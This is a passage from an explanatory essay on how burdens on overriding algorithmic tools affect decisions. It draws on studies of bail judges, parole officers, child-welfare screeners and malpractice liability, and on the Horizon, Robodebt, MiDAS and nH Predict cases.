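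Randomisation avoids part of the missing-outcome problem. If defendants are randomly split into two groups of 1,000, and the judge sees the tool for only one group, about the same number in each would get into trouble if released, even though nobody knows that number. If the judge releases 750 people from each group, and 150 get into trouble without the tool but only 130 with it, then the judge with the tool must have detained 20 more people who would have got into trouble and 20 fewer who would not. That is 40 fewer mistakes, although the total number of mistakes remains unknown.

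In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to 1,891 cases. They treated cash bail as the strict decision and a signature bond as the lenient one.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge more lenient than the tool | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge stricter than the tool | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% |

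Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it slightly more often, but did not measurably change the judge's error rate. There was also no clear sign that the judge became better at overriding the tool correctly, either in cases where it recommended cash bail or in cases where it did not.

The trial never let the tool decide alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range of possible results for that comparison. Even so, following the tool would have meant requiring cash from significantly more people who would have stayed out of trouble. Llama 3, an openly available language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts. Much stronger models now exist, and the trial cannot show how they would perform. These results are interim and cover about 40% of the trial's cases.

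The tool beat most judges in the mid-Atlantic city but did worse than the judge in Dane County. The courts and tools differed, and so did the comparisons. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues set the tool to release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool with its official cut-offs. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in about 25%. A tool can rank defendants well and still give bad recommendations because its designers set the cut-off too low. Making it harder for judges to override a tool enforces its cut-off as well as its ranking, and in Dane County this would probably have led to more needless demands for cash.

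### Overrides by parole officers

Parole officers supervise people after release from prison, so their decisions leave fewer outcomes hidden than pretrial decisions do. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined how officers in Georgia used a risk score from 1 to 10. The recommended level was standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. Officers could choose a different level.

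Assamidanov and Powell focused on 8,352 people whose scores lay near a boundary between levels. Officers followed the tool's recommendation for 6,157 of them, chose closer supervision for 1,254 and chose lighter supervision for 941. Within three years, police had rearrested 62% of those supervised as recommended, 55% of those supervised more closely and 63% of those supervised more lightly. The researchers relied on what they describe as random assignment of officers to conclude that closer supervision than the tool advised reduced reoffending, while lighter supervision had no significant effect and saved resources.

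The officers may not have better judgement than the bail judges, even though their record looks much better, because supervision itself can change behaviour. If closer supervision helps almost anyone, officers who order more of it will get good results however they choose people. A test of their judgement would need to give the same amount of extra supervision to people chosen by the score, just as the bail study held the release rate equal. The people under closer supervision were also slightly older and had fewer past arrests for property and drug offences, which may account for part of the lower rearrest rate in the raw figures.

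The lighter-supervision result is more useful to a parole department. If those overrides did no harm, requiring a supervisor to approve them would mostly have taken up officers' time. However, finding no significant effect among 941 people does not rule out a modest one.

### Whose overrides would friction prevent?

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than the tool. Making it harder for judges to override the tool could therefore reduce mistakes, depending on which overrides it prevented.

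Based on the working paper's averages, the tool recommended detaining roughly 16 of every 100 defendants, and judges released about nine of those. Some 29% of people released against the tool's advice got into trouble. The tool recommended releasing the other 84, but about ten of them stayed in jail. The paper's estimates imply that only around one in ten of those detainees would have got into trouble if released, although this figure is very uncertain.

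| Override, per 100 defendants | Corrective | Detrimental |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released someone the tool would detain | 6 | 3 |
| Judge detained someone the tool would release | 1 | 9 |

If all mistakes count equally, the lenient overrides did more good than harm, and the harsh ones caused nearly all the damage. Few people would count them equally, though. People released by lenient overrides had a 29% chance of an incident, so releasing them was the better choice only if an incident is less than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless detention. For people detained by harsh overrides, the chance was 10%, so detention was the better choice only if an incident is more than nine times as bad. Both kinds of override were mistaken on average for anyone who puts the ratio between 2.4 and nine. Outside that range, one kind is worth keeping, and a court that made both equally hard would discourage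 some decisions it wanted.

Kentucky's law put its small burden only on judges who were harsher than the recommendation, because it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Public opinion tends to discourage lenient overrides instead, since an opponent can easily campaign on a crime committed by someone the judge released against a tool's advice. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail went on to kill. Critics complained in part that the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

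In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges running in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Soon afterwards they went back to their usual practice. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so scrutiny reduced lenient overrides without noticeably improving the judges' decisions. A written form may not affect judges the way an election does, but this is direct evidence that more pressure against overriding does not by itself make judges better at choosing when to override.

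Friction could also affect skilled and less skilled judges differently. In the 2023 working paper, the skilled group's decisions lowered misconduct by 1.5 percentage points relative to the tool, while the less skilled group's decisions raised it by 3.5 points. The average increase across both groups was 2.4 points, which implies that the less skilled group handled about 78% of cases. A rule that stopped every override by the skilled judges would raise overall misconduct by about 0.3 points. Stopping about one in eight of the other group's overrides would offset that increase, assuming those overrides were typical. In that city, even badly targeted friction would probably have reduced misconduct. This conclusion depends on most judges being worse than the tool at its cut-off, which was not the case in Dane County.

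A requirement to give reasons might be badly targeted in this way. "Out-of-state address" and "no telephone number" are quick to write and sound relevant to whether someone will return to court, so the less skilled judges could easily find a reason. A skilled judge who thinks that treatment will keep a defendant out of trouble may need to explain much more. The earlier broken-leg example suggested that a person overriding an AI should cite a fact the AI did not have. Both reasons would pass that test, because the tool in this city did not use addresses or telephone numbers. A stricter standard would also require that the fact predict misconduct, which a court can check against its own records.

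People should carry only a light burden of proof for some departures from a formula, because the formula's data are wrong or incomplete. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They found that 2% to 33% of decisions, depending on the magistrate, could not be explained by any accurate simple model of that magistrate's habits. When they read the records for a sample of these decisions, every one involved a data or form error, charges outside the county that were missing from the database, or a case detail that the data did not include.

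These magistrates were departing from their own patterns, not overriding a risk tool, and someone who reads a file looking for an explanation is likely to find one. Still, the sample suggests that unusual decisions often rest on real facts. The disagreement between magistrates was more worrying. In similar cases, a magistrate repeated their earlier decision about 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. If a court introduced a risk tool there, many overrides would come from a magistrate's standing preference about young defendants and would recur across cases. A court can reasonably require just a brief note for an exception that corrects a wrong record, but a repeated preference needs a stronger justification because the magistrate is in effect replacing the court's rule with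 a personal one.

### When a judge is not trying to predict misconduct

That preference might be sensible. A judge may think that jail does special harm to the young, or that a parent with a steady job has more to lose from a week's detention. The judge can then agree with every prediction the tool makes and still override it. Researchers call these other considerations omitted payoffs. In a study that measures only misconduct, the judge will appear less accurate because the judge was pursuing a goal the study did not measure.

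The strength of this objection depends on the law. In the mid-Atlantic city, bail judges could consider a fact only if it bore on the risk of misconduct, so a judge who detained people for other reasons was breaking the rules. Under Wisconsin law, the judge in Dane County had to consider ties to the community along with the two risks. At sentencing, judges may also consider how serious the crime was, what punishment the offender deserves, and whether the sentence will deter others. A tool that predicts reoffending covers only part of that decision, so its accuracy is no reason to make judges justify the other parts.

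Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a study by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of how Virginia judges departed from a sentencing tool's advice. An offender's age, marital status and employment predicted departures towards leniency. Black offenders, however, received longer sentences relative to the advice, which may reflect bias. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that judges also relied on the tool less over time. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that always following the tool's advice to divert people from prison would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. Whether judges erred in departing from that advice depends on how one weighs less imprisonment against more reoffending.

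Making it easier to override uncertain predictions would not remove the bias. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a design that warns a judge when the model is unsure. In its most worrying scenario, the model predicts low risk with some uncertainty, the judge takes the warning as permission to disregard the prediction, and then sentences harshly because of a stereotype. The scenario is hypothetical, with no data on how often it occurs, but the racial pattern in Virginia makes it plausible.

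A court could ask judges who override a risk tool whether they dispute its prediction or accept it but have another reason. It could then check the disputed predictions against what released defendants did, using comparisons like those above to account for those who were detained. An appeal court or a legislature would need to review the other reasons, because misconduct rates can't show whether a judge was right to release a defendant because of their youth.

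## How costly overrides can preserve a model's mistakes

A court can check disputed predictions only while judges still dispute them. If overriding a model is too burdensome, people stop doing it, and the organisation loses one of its main sources of information about when the model is wrong. Entrenchment is when a model's mistakes last longer because overriding it is burdensome or because nobody treats overrides as evidence.

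Making an AI harder to override can lead to further restrictions on overriding it. Suppose a hospital makes overriding harder, so doctors challenge fewer of the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Each unchallenged answer becomes the final decision and appears to have been right. The AI's recorded accuracy rises or holds steady, which the hospital takes as a reason to make overriding harder still.

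### One round of the loop

In the earlier hospital example, the software is right on 900 of 1,000 prescriptions, and doctors make 60 corrective overrides and 40 detrimental ones. If the hospital counts an answer as an error only when a doctor overrode it and a later review sided with the doctor, it finds 60 of the 100 errors, even if the reviews are perfect. It would then estimate the software's accuracy at 94% instead of the true 90%.

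The hospital now requires a written reason for each override, which halves both kinds. The hospital then finds only 30 errors, so recorded accuracy rises to 97%. Encouraged by this, it also requires a colleague's approval, and overrides halve again.

| What an override takes | Corrective and detrimental overrides | Recorded accuracy | True accuracy | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 and 40 | 94% | 90% | 80 |
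| A written reason | 30 and 20 | 97% | 90% | 90 |
| A reason and approval | 15 and 10 | 98.5% | 90% | 95 |
| Overrides forbidden | 0 and 0 | 100% | 90% | 100 |

In the other hospital from that example, where only 20 of the 100 overrides were corrective, the same steps would reduce the number of wrong decisions. Recorded accuracy would rise there too, from 98% to 99% and then 99.5%. Managers who watch only that figure would see improvement in both hospitals, although friction does harm in one of them.

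The inflated figure also raises the standard of proof. As in the broken-leg example, a fact justifies overriding software with 90% accuracy only if it is more than nine times as likely when the software is wrong as when it is right. A hospital that believed the 98.5% figure would require the fact to be about 66 times as likely. A doctor whose fact was 20 times as likely would be right to override the software but would fail the hospital's test.

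Retraining can make this worse. If the hospital uses signed prescriptions as examples of correct answers, 40 of the 1,000 examples repeat the software's mistakes when doctors can override it without giving a reason, and 70 do when doctors must write one.

The loop depends on the hospital learning about errors mainly through overrides. It weakens if the hospital also finds errors in other ways, such as when a patient bleeds or someone audits a random sample of cases. It is strongest where no one can see what the other decision would have led to, as when a judge denies bail. It is also strongest where following the AI leaves a record that makes the AI look correct, as when someone repays a debt they never owed.

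### Models that change their own data

Even a complete record of outcomes can mislead once people act on a model's predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that uses tumour growth to predict who will be alive in six months, and treats only the patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the people it would have helped.

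Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survived for six months. If radiotherapy doubles six-month survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but doesn't change it for the others, 60 and 20 survive under the new policy, so 20 more people die within six months.

The model now looks better, because its accuracy at telling survivors from the rest has risen from 60% to 71% on the pairwise measure used earlier for pretrial tools, with ties counting as half. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this measure never falls in a simple setting where a hospital used to treat everyone and now withholds treatment from the group with worse prospects, as long as the treatment helps. This holds however accurate the model was on the old data.

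A few overrides could expose the harm. If some doctors kept treating patients with fast-growing tumours, about 40% of those patients would survive instead of 20%, unless the doctors had picked unusually healthy ones. Requiring special permission for such treatment would remove the cases that could prove the policy wrong.

A calibration check would at least give a warning, because the model still predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive. But if the centre responds by updating the model, the new forecast will be 20%, and radiotherapy will look even more futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated before and after its introduction has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for deciding treatment.

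Successful use can have the opposite effect and make a good model look bad. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated treating patients whom a published model had flagged, with some treatments preventing the bad outcome. Because each patient saved by a warning counted as a false alarm, the model's measured accuracy fell significantly as treatment became more frequent and more effective, even though the model had not changed.

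Retraining on such data teaches a model to stop giving correct warnings. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this in 2023 with records of about 130,000 intensive care admissions. In the simulation, clinicians acted on a model's predictions of death, and the researchers then retrained the model on the resulting data. When both versions were set to catch 90% of deaths, the retrained one was 9% to 39% worse at clearing patients who were not in danger. Developers in Scotland faced the same problem in practice. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes how they built a new version of a model while family doctors could already see and act on the old version's scores.

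So accuracy measured after a model comes into use can be wrong in either direction. A hospital that used it to decide how hard a model should be to override could make a harmful model harder to override and a life-saving one easier. The hospital would need to know what treatment patients used to receive, and ideally how similar patients fare without the model.

### Screeners who saw through a faulty score

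Some of the best evidence that people can catch a machine's faults comes from a technical glitch in a child-welfare tool. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the hotline staff who decide whether to investigate each call a tool that scores the risk to children from 1 to 20. The tool marked some of the highest-scoring calls as "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. The glitch then fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared workers' decisions with both the scores they saw and the scores they should have seen.

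Workers investigated 66% of the calls that the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the calls whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. After social workers visited, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

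More than half of the calls wrongly marked for mandatory investigation were still investigated, though some may have deserved it for other reasons. When a score was too high but not among the highest, workers showed no clear sign of discounting it.

Workers could investigate a low-scoring call without asking anyone, but they needed approval to drop a mandatory one. The county did not try the tool without the approval rule, so nobody knows how many more mistakes workers would have caught. The study also compared the tool's scores with those the model would have given with the right inputs, so its findings apply to corrupted data, and much less to errors in the model itself.

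De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers still heard the calls and could read the county's records, including the family histories that the tool was miscounting. The workers had also learned to judge calls before the tool arrived, unlike later recruits. Even so, they apparently corrected individual cases without recognising the glitch. The researchers suggest that the workers might have noticed it if the screen had displayed the model's inputs. An override can correct one decision but leave the fault to affect later calls, unless someone looks for a pattern.

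In a later study of the same county, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that following the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that the workers' decisions narrowed it to 9%. A smaller gap does not prove that workers made fewer mistakes. Overrides also do not narrow racial gaps everywhere. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) cites evidence that judges' overrides of pretrial tools more often favour white defendants.

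Riley also interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, most of them in Virginia, and found that many overrides are never logged. An officer there who formally overrides the tool must give the court a written reason. Many officers acknowledged shifting the inputs or outputs without a formal override. For example, the form asks whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week, and one officer was happy to count work that the defendant did not declare for tax. Such an answer can change the score, and the officer then appears to agree with the tool. Riley did not measure whether having to give a written reason pushes officers towards such methods. If it does, the requirement hides disagreement without reducing it, and the court loses the evidence it would need to improve the tool.

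### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

From the late 1990s, the British Post Office kept its branches' accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu system. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches had to cover any shortfall it showed. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, based on Horizon data. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon's first use in 1996.

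English law once put the burden on whoever relied on the computer. As Baroness Chakrabarti explained in a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026), section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a prosecutor to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly, and that any fault had not affected its output. Christie (2023) recounts that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office wanted the repeal, which took effect in 2000.

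Courts then applied an older presumption, which covers "mechanical instruments" in general in the wording Green (2023) gives in *Computer says guilty*. They assume that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A sub-postmaster therefore had to produce evidence of a fault in Horizon before the prosecution had to prove that the system was sound. Chakrabarti argued that this in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases.

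Sub-postmasters could see that the cash in the till did not match the figure on the screen, but not why. Fujitsu held the records of known errors. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that sub-postmasters also lacked the computing and forensic accounting skills to rebut the presumption. Judges often refuse to order the other side to disclose material about its computers, according to IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). Before her trial in 2010, the sub-postmaster Seema Misra argued repeatedly that the Post Office had disclosed too little about Horizon, but the trial went ahead and she was sent to prison.

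The convictions then helped protect the system. After Misra's conviction, a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped it would discourage other defendants from attacking Horizon. Other sub-postmasters pleaded guilty in the hope of avoiding prison, or repaid money they had never taken, and these pleas and repayments made Horizon's figures look correct.

People whom the Post Office did not control exposed the truth. Journalists and members of Parliament collected cases, and about 550 sub-postmasters sued together. Their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's error records, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls. The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in large numbers in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute.

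Keeping section 69 might not have prevented this. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills had been working. A Fujitsu employee could probably have given similar assurances about Horizon. The prosecution would have carried the burden of proof, but the standard could have been too low to matter.

The presumption has survived several attempts to remove it. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on it in January 2025. In March 2026 Chakrabarti proposed abolishing it. Her amendment would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament, Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister indicated that she would deal with the problem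 through court rules. The bill became law on 29 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

Two days later, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, the judges and lawyers who write those rules, discussed a draft. The committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The committee approved the draft for consultation with members of the House of Lords. According to the committee's *1 May 2026 agenda*, the draft was meant only to encourage compliance with conditions that already exist. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which came into force on 5 October, did not change the part on hearsay, where the draft belonged, and left the presumption in place.

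The committee's worry about cost is reasonable because so many prosecutions use some computer record, but Chakrabarti's amendment would have required proof only after a reasonable challenge. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords that France, Germany and India all demand more proof of reliability and that their criminal courts still function. In the same debate, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron raised the harder question of how anyone can challenge a glitch without proper access to the system that produced it.

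Probable Futures, a group of academics, told the government that both the old rule, section 69, and the presumption that replaced it are out of date now that police use AI systems whose outputs are probabilities. A face-matching program can work exactly as designed and still identify the wrong person in one case out of ten, so proof that it was "operating properly" would not help a defendant it had wrongly identified.

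### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to look for benefit overpayments. It compared the earnings people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't seem to match, the scheme often spread the annual figure evenly across the year.

Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits for the other half. Their A$13,000 in earnings averages A$500 across the year's 26 fortnights. The scheme would count A$500 of undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits.

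To defeat the claim, people had to prove what they had earned each fortnight, sometimes more than five years earlier. Many no longer had the payslips, and some of their employers had closed. Previously, officials had often asked employers for this information themselves. Under Robodebt, if a person did not reply or could not find the documents, the average became the basis for a debt.

Some people did win their appeals. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the rulings helped the people who had appealed and almost nobody else. This is a plain case of entrenchment, because the government kept using the method after being told of the error.

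In a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was not valid. When the court approved a settlement for other victims in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023.

### MiDAS

Michigan went further and let a computer decide who was guilty of fraud. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, which compared information from claimants with information from their employers. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. The questions included whether the person had intentionally given false information, but the form didn't properly explain which information was in doubt. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could treat the case as fraud without any staff reviewing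 the file.

Claimants had to show that a discrepancy was innocent, often without knowing what it was. Many never saw the questionnaire, because the agency had posted it to online accounts they had stopped using when they found work. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Claimants' lawyers and a federal lawsuit exposed the problem, and the agency stopped making fully automatic findings of fraud in 2015. It later reviewed the cases from the first two years and reversed 85% of the about 40,000 findings that MiDAS had made alone, and 44% of the about 22,600 in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped. But staff involvement was not enough to prevent a large share of wrong findings.

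### Cases that people remember because they failed

Horizon, Robodebt and MiDAS are famous because they went badly wrong. People rarely write case reports about an accounting system that correctly identified a theft the branch manager denied. These cases therefore cannot show how often placing the burden of proof on people preserves a machine's mistakes, or how many good decisions it preserves. Michigan's review gives an error rate for MiDAS's fraud findings but does not cover the claims the system let through.

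These cases are also weak evidence against basing the difficulty of an override on a system's measured accuracy, because none of the organisations had established accuracy before placing the burden on people. Robodebt's central step was dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, and Horizon was bookkeeping software. Measuring accuracy would have been easy in Michigan, where 85% of the automatic findings were wrong. A manual check of 20 random findings would have turned up about 17 errors.

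## How blame and legal rules put a price on overriding

Benefit claimants in Michigan had to do visible work to dispute the computer's finding. A doctor who can dismiss an AI's answer with one click may still be held responsible for that decision years later if the patient is harmed. That prospect also discourages overriding, even though it isn't visible on the screen.

Suppose a doctor thinks the AI's treatment has a 9% chance of harming the patient and another treatment has a 7% chance. Harmed patients win their lawsuits 40% of the time if the doctor followed the AI and 60% of the time if the doctor overrode it. Following the AI then carries a 3.6% chance of losing a lawsuit, and overriding it a 4.2% chance. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid losing a lawsuit will choose the AI's treatment, even though it is more likely to harm the patient. This happens because doctors get more blame for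 harm after overriding the AI than after following it. If harmed patients won equally often either way, the treatment that was safer for the patient would also be safer for the doctor.

### Which mistake people blame more

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each read one of four stories about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every story, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means less liability.

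*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with American and German adults. It added 248 physicians from German university hospitals because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
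|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Overridden | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Overridden | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an evident slip.)

A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose ends up giving the unusual one, so the fairest comparison is between doctors who gave the same dose. In 2020, doctors lost 1.2 points for overriding the AI, whichever dose they gave, and only 0.7 for giving the unusual dose. In the American repeat, the penalty for overriding was 0.4 points for either dose. People may have become more forgiving, but the question's wording also changed slightly. In the German results, the penalty was clear among physicians only when the doctor gave the unusual dose, and among other adults only when the doctor gave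 the standard one.

In these ratings, a doctor who rejects an AI's recommendation of an unusual dose gains credit for giving standard care but loses about as much for overriding the AI. Legal scholars had instead expected doctors to be safest if they stuck to standard care whatever the AI recommended. A doctor loses the most credit by overriding an AI that recommends standard care, because that departs from both the AI and the standard. Such a doctor might know a decisive fact about the patient that neither the guideline nor the AI takes into account.

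People in the forecasting experiments lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, but people in this study were fairly forgiving of a doctor who had trusted an AI that turned out to be wrong.

### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two malpractice cases, one about an abnormality in a patient's chest and the other about a stroke patient's brain bleed. The radiologist missed the problem in every version of each case.

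In the stroke case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, and 50% did when an AI had also missed the bleeding. The share rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist disagreed.

Some of the extra blame may be fair, because the AI's flag gave the radiologist a reason to look again. But a trial about missed bleeding can only involve a correct flag. When a radiologist correctly dismisses a false flag, nobody is harmed or sues, so a jury sees the detrimental override but not the corrective ones, which might outnumber it.

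When the AI had also missed the bleeding, telling participants how often its all-clears were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein says that knowing about AI's errors also makes people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it.

The same research group published a follow-up with 282 participants in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In the case they judged, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan and the radiologist again found no bleeding. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of the study, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag. The figure was 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the flag. That is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment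 when no AI was used, so a first reading without the AI may remove most of the added liability risk of disagreeing with it.

The second radiologist both read the scan twice and formed an independent opinion, so the experiment cannot separate their effects on blame. AJMC (2026), a medical news site, adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses something. The extra reading also takes time, and the experiment, which measured only blame, gives no evidence that two readings catch more bleeding.

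In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, co-author Grayson Baird argues that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are too severe for radiologists, and that patients undergo needless follow-up tests and anxiety as a result. Missing a bleed is much worse than ordering an extra scan, so some pressure against dismissing flags is useful. But a radiologist who fears a jury unaware of error rates faces the same pressure whether the AI's flags are right half the time or one time in fifty.

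### From mock jurors to verdicts

The researchers assigned the stories at random, so they can be confident that the AI's role changed people's opinions. But they cannot predict verdicts from those opinions. Real jurors hear a judge's instructions and testimony from opposing experts, then deliberate. Most malpractice claims settle before trial. A judge can also end a case early if the doctor indisputably gave standard care, so a doctor who rejects an unusual dose is probably safer in court than the ratings suggest.

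Every story also involved a harmed patient, but a doctor's risk of liability depends partly on how likely harm is, as Tobia and colleagues point out. A doctor who is confident that the AI's advice would hurt the patient may reduce that risk by overriding it, even if jurors would judge a failed override more harshly.

Lawyers negotiate settlements with juries in mind, and doctors act on what they expect to happen. A mistaken belief about liability can therefore discourage a doctor from overriding an AI as much as a correct belief would.

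### What clinicians expect

Doctors worry about being blamed whether they follow an AI or override it. All ten physicians in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about relying on an AI without thinking critically, which could count as negligence. One also worried that documenting whether they had accepted or rejected its recommendation could affect their liability. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 clinicians were concerned about the legal implications of not following an AI, while two thought it could help them justify their decisions. These interviews are too few to show how common each fear is.

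Doctors who think a logged disagreement could be used against them have a reason to avoid creating one, much as some officers in Virginia adjusted a risk tool's inputs without formally overriding it.

Doctors may also try to share the blame. The physicians in *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of a drug recommendation tool, wanted the tool to connect them with a trusted person who could check its output. They also wanted to consult a colleague and document their consensus. Consulting a colleague would add a second opinion to disputed cases, but a doctor looking for protection may choose someone likely to agree.

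### Nurses and sepsis alerts

Nurses often have less authority than doctors to override an alert. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report about Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beebe was sure the algorithm had failed to account for the patient's leukaemia. She said she would have needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could have faced discipline if she was wrong, so she drew the patient's blood. The test for sepsis was negative.

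The medical center described its rules differently. It said that drawing blood after an alert was recommended but not required, that a nurse who disagreed should use clinical judgement and contact the physician, and that nurses faced discipline only for overrides "blatantly against standards of care". But Beebe acted on the rule she believed applied.

One negative test does not show that the protocol was wrong, since missing sepsis is far worse than an unnecessary blood test. The case for obeying the protocol is weaker when the response it requires is dangerous. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada whose patient had very low blood pressure and triggered a sepsis alert. The protocol called for intravenous fluids, but Hart saw a dialysis catheter and warned that her failing kidneys might not cope with the fluids. The charge nurse told him to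 go ahead anyway. Hart refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument chose a different treatment.

Hart's catheter is a real broken-leg case, and the hospital caught it partly because a doctor happened to be within earshot. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement rather than replacing it.

In a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Among those nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% could not override it at all. The union campaigns on this issue, and nobody checked whether the nurses were right about the patients, so the figures reflect perceived restrictions and are weak evidence of how many good overrides hospitals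 prevented.

### Staying close to a predicted length of stay

An employer can also discourage overrides by setting a target. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older Americans in private Medicare plans would need nursing home care after leaving hospital.

The news outlet STAT investigated the program using internal documents and interviews. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) reports that naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days, and later within 1%. Employees who strayed too far from the predictions could lose their jobs, according to the project description in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

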